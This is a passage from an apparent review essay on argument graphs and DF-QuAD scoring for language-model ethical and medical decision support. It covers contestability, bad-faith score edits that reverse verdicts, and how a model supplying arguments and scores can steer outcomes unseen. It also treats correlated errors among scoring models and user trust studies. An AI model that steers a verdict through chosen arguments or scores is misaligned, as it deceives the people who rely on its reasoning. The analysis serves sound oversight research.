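For the longer radiotherapy, they changed six base scores. They lowered those of four supporting arguments from around 0.9 to 0.75 each and raised those of two attacking arguments, one from 0.85 to 0.97 and the other from 0.80 to 0.90. Under DF-QuAD, these changes reduce the treatment's strength from 0.515 to just under 0.4996. The drop is small because several strong supporting arguments have a combined strength close to 1 even after each is weakened.

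After both corrections, all nine recommendations for this patient matched their labels. Across all patients, the match rate rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, or about 250 more matching decisions. The new rate is slightly higher than that of direct scoring with the same model.

This is good evidence that one person's correction can help others, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew the correct labels, and the 360 patients were combinations of a few values, so a third of them had a tumour in the thalamus. Real patients vary more. The correction for surgery supplied a medical fact that anyone can check, whereas the one for radiotherapy adjusted numbers until the result dropped below a threshold.

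#### General graphs for ethical decisions

A care provider could build similar graphs from its confidentiality policy, with options such as telling a relative, telling a doctor or telling nobody. If the nurse added E to the general graph, with the condition that the patient has a doctor who can help without informing the family, the assistant would consider E for every later patient who met that condition. Conditions could also give less weight to a patient's request for silence when his life is in immediate danger.

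But bad corrections also affect other cases. If the relative lowered C in the general graph, the assistant would give less weight to every patient's request for silence. ArgEval's definition of global contestability requires a correction to improve results on other cases according to a measure chosen in advance. For glioblastoma, the measure was agreement with the oncologist's rules. The care provider has no equivalent measure, so before accepting a general change it would have to rerun earlier cases and have people examine each verdict that the change reversed.

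### Who may contest, and when

The literature that Leofante and colleagues review suggests several groups who might contest a decision, including the people it affects, their representatives, groups bringing a joint complaint, subject experts and regulators. In the case, these people know different things. The man knows what he asked for and why, and his doctor can judge whether a phone call would protect him. A regulator could notice that the assistant overrides patients' wishes too often, which no single patient would see.

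The daughter has a strong interest in the decision, but if the assistant keeps quiet, she won't know there is anything to contest. Someone else would have to represent her interests without revealing the secret.

The assistant should show the graph to the man or a nurse before it tells her anything, unless the danger is too urgent to wait, because if telling her was wrong, recomputing R won't make her forget. If it wrongly keeps quiet, someone can contest the decision the next day and it can still tell her, provided that nothing has happened to the man in the meantime.

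When two people disagree about a score, the semantics doesn't determine whose number to use. If the man sets C to 0.9 and the relative then sets it to 0.3, a simple program will use 0.3 because it came last. A developer needs a rule about who may change which scores. Limits like those Kampik and colleagues place on their search could serve as permissions. The man could then set the score for his own request and the doctor could set the one for E, but the relative could change neither.

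### Contests made in bad faith

The contestability properties apply equally to honest and dishonest corrections. A relative who simply wants to be told could lower C's score to 0.39, or add an unopposed reason for telling the daughter with a score slightly above 0.5. Either change would reverse the verdict under DF-QuAD, and a tool that solves the inverse problem would calculate the exact scores needed. Leofante and colleagues point to earlier work on identifying malicious behaviour in debates with several participants, but don't explain how it would apply to a system like ArgLLM.

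A developer can make abuse harder by requiring people to object with arguments, which others can answer, instead of changing scores without giving a reason. Suppose the relative attacks C with the argument that a promise of silence can lapse when a life is at risk, and this scores 0.5. C falls to 0.35, R rises to 0.525, and the assistant would tell the daughter. The doctor then replies that the man is in no immediate danger, and this scores 0.6. The reply reduces the relative's argument to 0.20, so C rises to 0.56 and R falls to 0.42. The assistant does not tell her, and the record shows what each person said.

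Someone still has to score the new arguments. If the relative scores them, the problem returns, and if the model does, an unverified judgment again determines how much an objection counts. A named person at the care provider could approve the scores, which would be slower but would make that person responsible for them. The system should also keep the original graph, so that a reviewer can see who changed what and undo the changes.

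### Evidence from real users

Freedman and colleagues, Yin and colleagues, and the ArgEval researchers all leave user studies to future work, so there is almost no evidence of how well people contest decisions with these graphs. The contests they report are examples the researchers made themselves or searches by an algorithm.

Leofante and colleagues cite user studies in which being able to contest an AI system's decisions affected how fair people thought the system was. This may also have a downside, since people might trust a system more because they can object to it, even if their objections rarely change anything. Vasileiou and colleagues mention evidence that the format of an explanation affects how well patients and doctors understand it and how much they trust it. They also ask whether checking and correcting an argument graph takes longer than making the decision without one, and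 whether people can find the mistakes.

An experiment that compares people who read the graph with people who read the model's written reasoning should include a third group that sees only the facts of the case. If nurses in that group suggested calling the doctor more often than nurses who saw the graph without E, the graph would be distracting them from the missing argument, and the guarantee about what happens when somebody adds E would be of little use.

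## Which guarantees hold when a model supplies every input

A proof that DF-QuAD behaves well applies to every graph, including graphs full of false or one-sided arguments, so it gives no reason to trust one graph more than another. Any such reason has to come from whoever built or checked the graph.

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* calls its method's guarantee "procedural faithfulness", which is accurate because the guarantee covers only the procedure. Galitsky writes more bluntly that producing supporting and attacking arguments "only formalizes reasoning" without validating it.

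### How little it takes to reverse a verdict

A short calculation makes the objection exact. Suppose the root is neutral, the attacks on it have a combined strength $a$, and its supports have a smaller combined strength $s$, so DF-QuAD rejects the proposed action. The model then adds one more supporter with score $x$, which nothing attacks. The supporting side now has strength $1 - (1-s)(1-x)$, and this exceeds $a$ when

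$$x > 1 - \frac{1-a}{1-s}.$$

In the case of the man and his daughter, C gives $a = 0.7$ and the weakened H gives $s = 0.40$, so the new supporter needs a score above $1 - 0.3/0.6 = 0.5$. If $a$ is below 1, the required score is also below 1, so one more supporter can always reverse the verdict. Swapping $a$ and $s$ gives the score that an extra attacker needs to reverse a positive verdict.

The new argument can change the decision even if it is true. "She would want to know" is probably true, and a scorer could easily give it 0.55, which is enough to make the assistant tell her. Limiting the scores doesn't help unless the developer also limits the number of arguments, because seven unopposed supporters scored at 0.1 have the same effect together. Under quadratic energy, a single unopposed supporter scored above 0.06 is enough.

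Value-based frameworks have no scores, but the model can influence the result through the value labels instead. Every audience has to rank the value "truth" first. If the model falsely claims that the man has withdrawn his request and that he has no doctor, and labels both claims "truth", they defeat C and E for every audience. H then survives, and the assistant tells the daughter regardless of whether the audience ranks health or autonomy second.

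Whoever controls the arguments and scores therefore controls the verdict. A developer might steer the verdict on purpose, for example because the daughter pays for the assistant. Training can also steer it. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, the model that writes the arguments gets more reward when they lead to the label in the training data, and the method would work the same way if the labels were wrong. The model may also just lean towards one side. A reader can't tell from the graph which of these causes is at work.

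### What the rule does guarantee

| Guarantee | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same graph always gives the same verdict | A program applies the same formula, threshold and tie rule each time | Whether the model would write the same graph again |
| Raising a score or adding an argument can move the root in only one direction | The graph is a scored tree, and the semantics has this property, as DF-QuAD does | Whether the verdict changes, and whether the edit was an improvement |
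| No two accepted arguments attack each other | The semantics is one of Dung's, and no audience overrides an attack | Conflicts that nobody drew as attacks, and whether the accepted arguments are true |
| A reader can trace the verdict to particular arguments and scores | The system keeps the whole graph, and no model changes the verdict afterwards | Why the model chose those arguments and scores |

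The third guarantee covers only the attacks the model draws. If the model draws none, the semantics accepts every argument, and the result still counts as consistent. In the case, the accepted set would then contain both H and C, which would require the assistant to both tell the daughter and keep quiet.

Models often miss attacks. *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2025) describes a system in which several language models write a risk assessment together. A smaller model then classifies pairs of statements as support, attack or unrelated, and a solver looks for large sets of mutually consistent statements. In a test on short argumentative texts, the smaller model missed about 30% of the attacks. Each missed attack could leave two conflicting statements in a set that the solver reports as consistent.

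### Why a proof checker gives more

A proof checker is a program that confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms by fixed rules. It can't check whether someone has translated the original question into the right formal statement, so it will accept a valid proof of the wrong one.

The proof checker rejects invalid steps even when the author is careless or dishonest, so nobody has to trust the author. A person has to read only the statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms. An argumentation semantics has no equivalent check. It takes the arrow from H to R as given, without testing whether H is a reason to tell the daughter, so anyone who doesn't trust the author has to read the whole graph and consider what it might leave out.

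Adding one argument to a graph can reverse the verdict, whereas adding lines to a proof can't make a false statement provable from true axioms. Dung's framework allows such reversals deliberately, because people should be able to change their conclusions when they learn something new. As a result, an untrustworthy author has much more power over an argument graph than over a proof.

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) tried using a proof checker for ethical reasoning in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*. They put together 103 cases, some adapted from existing collections, and many concern medical ethics. In one, a patient who is confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The conclusion is that you ought to treat the patient, and the explanation is that the refusal wasn't an autonomous decision.

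A language model translates the premises, explanation and conclusion into formal logic. A program checks that the premises don't contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL then tries to derive the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and rewrites the explanation, up to three times. The best combination, GPT-4o with a logic designed for obligations and permissions, produced a valid explanation in 77.67% of cases. Ordinary first-order logic did considerably worse, so the choice of logic matters, as the choice of semantics does for argument graphs.

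An explanation can be valid without being true, because validity only requires that the conclusion follow from the premises. When a proof fails because a premise is missing, the model can add the premise. In the case of the man and his daughter, adding "the assistant must do whatever protects him" would complete a valid proof that it should tell her. Mathematicians usually work from a few axioms settled in advance, but here the model can supply new ones for each case, and the moral disagreement is mostly about those new axioms. The proof still helps readers who reject the conclusion, because they must also reject at least one of the listed premises.

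### Checks on the inputs

The semantics doesn't check its inputs, so a person or another program has to.

#### Links to sources

If an argument links to a passage of text, a reader can check whether the passage exists and supports the argument. There is some evidence that such links help people spot errors. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports that people found a chatbot's incorrect statements less believable with citations than with program code or no explanation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier study in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources helped people accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones.

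Readers have to open a cited link to check that it supports the claim. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) discusses research on AI search engines whose citations looked trustworthy but didn't adequately support the claims beside them.

In the case, C could link to the message in which the man asked for silence. That would settle whether he asked, but not whether his request should count for 0.7. The app by Dejl and colleagues has the same limit. It can build a graph from a document the user uploads, but the language model still sets the base scores.

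#### Tests of the arrows

A program can also test whether an argument attacks its target. A common method is an entailment test, in which a model judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Cakar and Kristensson's classifier does a similar job, and its best version, a specially trained GPT-4.1, reached an F1 of 0.81 out of 1. With only five examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.72. A test with that error rate is useful for flagging arrows for a person to check, but it shouldn't delete them automatically, because it might remove an undercut like E.

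Cakar and Kristensson also let the user supply a list of facts, which can attack the models' statements but can't be attacked themselves. If the list included the daughter's job as an accountant, it would expose an invented argument that relies on her being a nurse. In their demonstration, they chose facts that contradicted statements in a risk assessment, and the system found the conflicts. This shows that the method can work, but it doesn't measure how many inventions the system would miss when nobody knows in advance where they are. A list of facts also can't expose a bad moral judgment.

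#### A second model, and why it may make the same mistakes

A developer can have one model write the arguments and another score them, so that no model scores its own arguments. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* uses separate models for writing and scoring, but both started as the same model, Qwen3-8B.

Models from different companies also share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more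 accurate models, even when they shared neither. A developer who replaces a scorer with a better one from another company may therefore gain less independence than expected.

In tests where one model marked another's answers, the marker overrated models less accurate than itself, especially related ones, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would have given too. A model that scores arguments could overrate a bad one for the same reason.

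Language models also make similar errors in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro suggests this is because the models learned from much of the same text and had similar training from human feedback, but didn't test these explanations. The 0.77 probably overstates the shared bias, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias about particular events.

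Even so, the figure shows how much correlation can matter. If $m$ scorers each have errors with standard deviation $s$, and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, their average score has standard deviation

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}}.$$

With one scorer and $s = 0.2$, random error reverses the verdict in the case about 14% of the time under DF-QuAD. Averaging three scorers with independent errors would reduce this rate to about 3%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.77, averaging three scorers would reduce the rate only to about 12%, and averaging a hundred would reduce it only to about 11%.

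Models seem to share moral tendencies too. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared several models with international surveys and found that the models portrayed moral views as more uniform across cultures than the surveys did. No model did much better than the others. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral reasoning was mostly utilitarian, whatever the language. If the writer and the scorer both judge mainly by outcomes, they might both favour H over C, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

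Galitsky's system, ValidArgLLM, has a similar weakness. It turns a model's medical knowledge into logical rules, runs a solver on them and treats a conflict with the model's answer as a sign of error. If that knowledge is wrong, the same mistake may appear in both the rules and the answer. With GPT-5, the system raised the F1 for detecting false answers from 0.49–0.61 to 0.68–0.77 across three sets of questions. But Galitsky had created the false answers by adding random details that didn't fit, which is the kind of error a consistency check should catch.

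#### Graphs that people approve in advance

People can check more if the system reuses its graphs, as ArgEval does in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*. Suppose a care provider approves the graph for deciding whether to tell a relative, with the original scores. C applies only if the patient has asked for silence, and E only if a doctor can help without telling the family. The provider can then see every possible verdict before the assistant is used with any patient.

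| Patient asked for silence | A doctor can help | R under DF-QuAD | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.35 | keep quiet |
| yes | no | 0.55 | tell |
| no | yes | 0.70 | tell |
| no | no | 0.90 | tell |

The second row shows that the assistant would override the request of any patient whose doctor can't help. The provider might find that unacceptable and raise C's score, or add a condition about how serious the danger is. The provider can make this judgment without deciding whether 0.7 is the correct score.

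This is the most effective of the four checks because the model can no longer add a convenient supporting argument when a case arrives. It decides only which conditions are met. It can still get those wrong. ArgEval, for example, failed to recognise that a tumour in the thalamus ruled out surgery. Each new condition also doubles the length of the table, so a graph with ten conditions needs 1,024 rows, and the provider would have to check a sample of them.

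Approval has to cover the arguments and scores as well as the list of options. An oncologist reviewed ArgEval's list of treatments and found it a useful basis for the experiment, but the model wrote and scored the arguments for each treatment.

### Whether the formal layer earns people's trust

Critics worry that a graph and a formula make a model's opinion look more reliable than it is. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the reasoning models write before they answer can raise trust without justifying it, because it resembles careful deliberation, and that people may then rely too much on the result. The worry applies at least as much to argument graphs, since a final strength of 0.35, computed by a published formula, looks more rigorous than a paragraph of reasoning.

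*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at diagrams of how an AI system had reached its decisions. When a language model added a written explanation, they reported understanding the system better and trusting it more, though these ratings do not show whether the system deserved that trust.

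Defenders reply that the graph gives people something definite to check. Cakar and Kristensson, who take the strongest position, point out that nobody can observe the processes in another person's brain either, and that society manages by judging the arguments people give. They want to judge models the same way and treat the explanation itself as the verification. The comparison is incomplete because people also judge a human adviser by their record, question them and hold them responsible for lying.

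Vasileiou and colleagues defend a more cautious version and warn that models may produce arguments that have the right style but violate a profession's standards. In their view, a doctor who distrusts the assistant can object to E's score or to a missing argument, rather than having to accept or reject its advice as a whole.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with 204 people in *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 15 puzzles, and after each one they saw a model's reasoning and could change their answer. Some saw the reasoning as a map of supporting and opposing arguments, and others saw the same content as organised text. In five of the puzzles, the model's reasoning led to a wrong answer.

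| Change when people saw a map instead of text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model's wrong answer | 14 points less often | no significant change |
| Corrected the model's error | 13 points more often | 23 points less often |
| Rejected the model's right answer | no significant change | 19 points more often |
| Satisfaction | lower | higher |

On the verbal puzzles, the maps helped only with the hard questions, where people followed wrong answers 20 points less often. This is good evidence against the claim that structure always makes people too trusting. But people preferred the maps on the visual puzzles, where the maps made their decisions worse. A developer who chose the format users preferred would therefore have chosen badly for both kinds of puzzle.

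Wang and colleagues think that the maps helped with verbal puzzles because each box matched a logical step that people could follow. In the visual puzzles, people had to turn shapes into statements before comparing them with the boxes. An ethical graph has something in common with both, because a nurse can follow the step from E to H but can't compare a score of 0.7 with anything. The puzzles also contained all the information needed to solve them, so a careful reader could notice when the map had left something out. The nurse can't tell from the daughter's case that an argument about the doctor is missing.

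The maps in this experiment had neither scores nor a computed verdict, so the study can't show whether a number like 0.35 makes people trust a verdict more than they should. Until someone tests that, it would be safer for the assistant to show what people have checked, and then the result. It could mark C as confirmed by the man's own message, E as confirmed by his doctor, and all three scores as the model's unchecked opinion. It could then show how wrong those scores would have to be to change the verdict, instead of presenting 0.35 as a finding.
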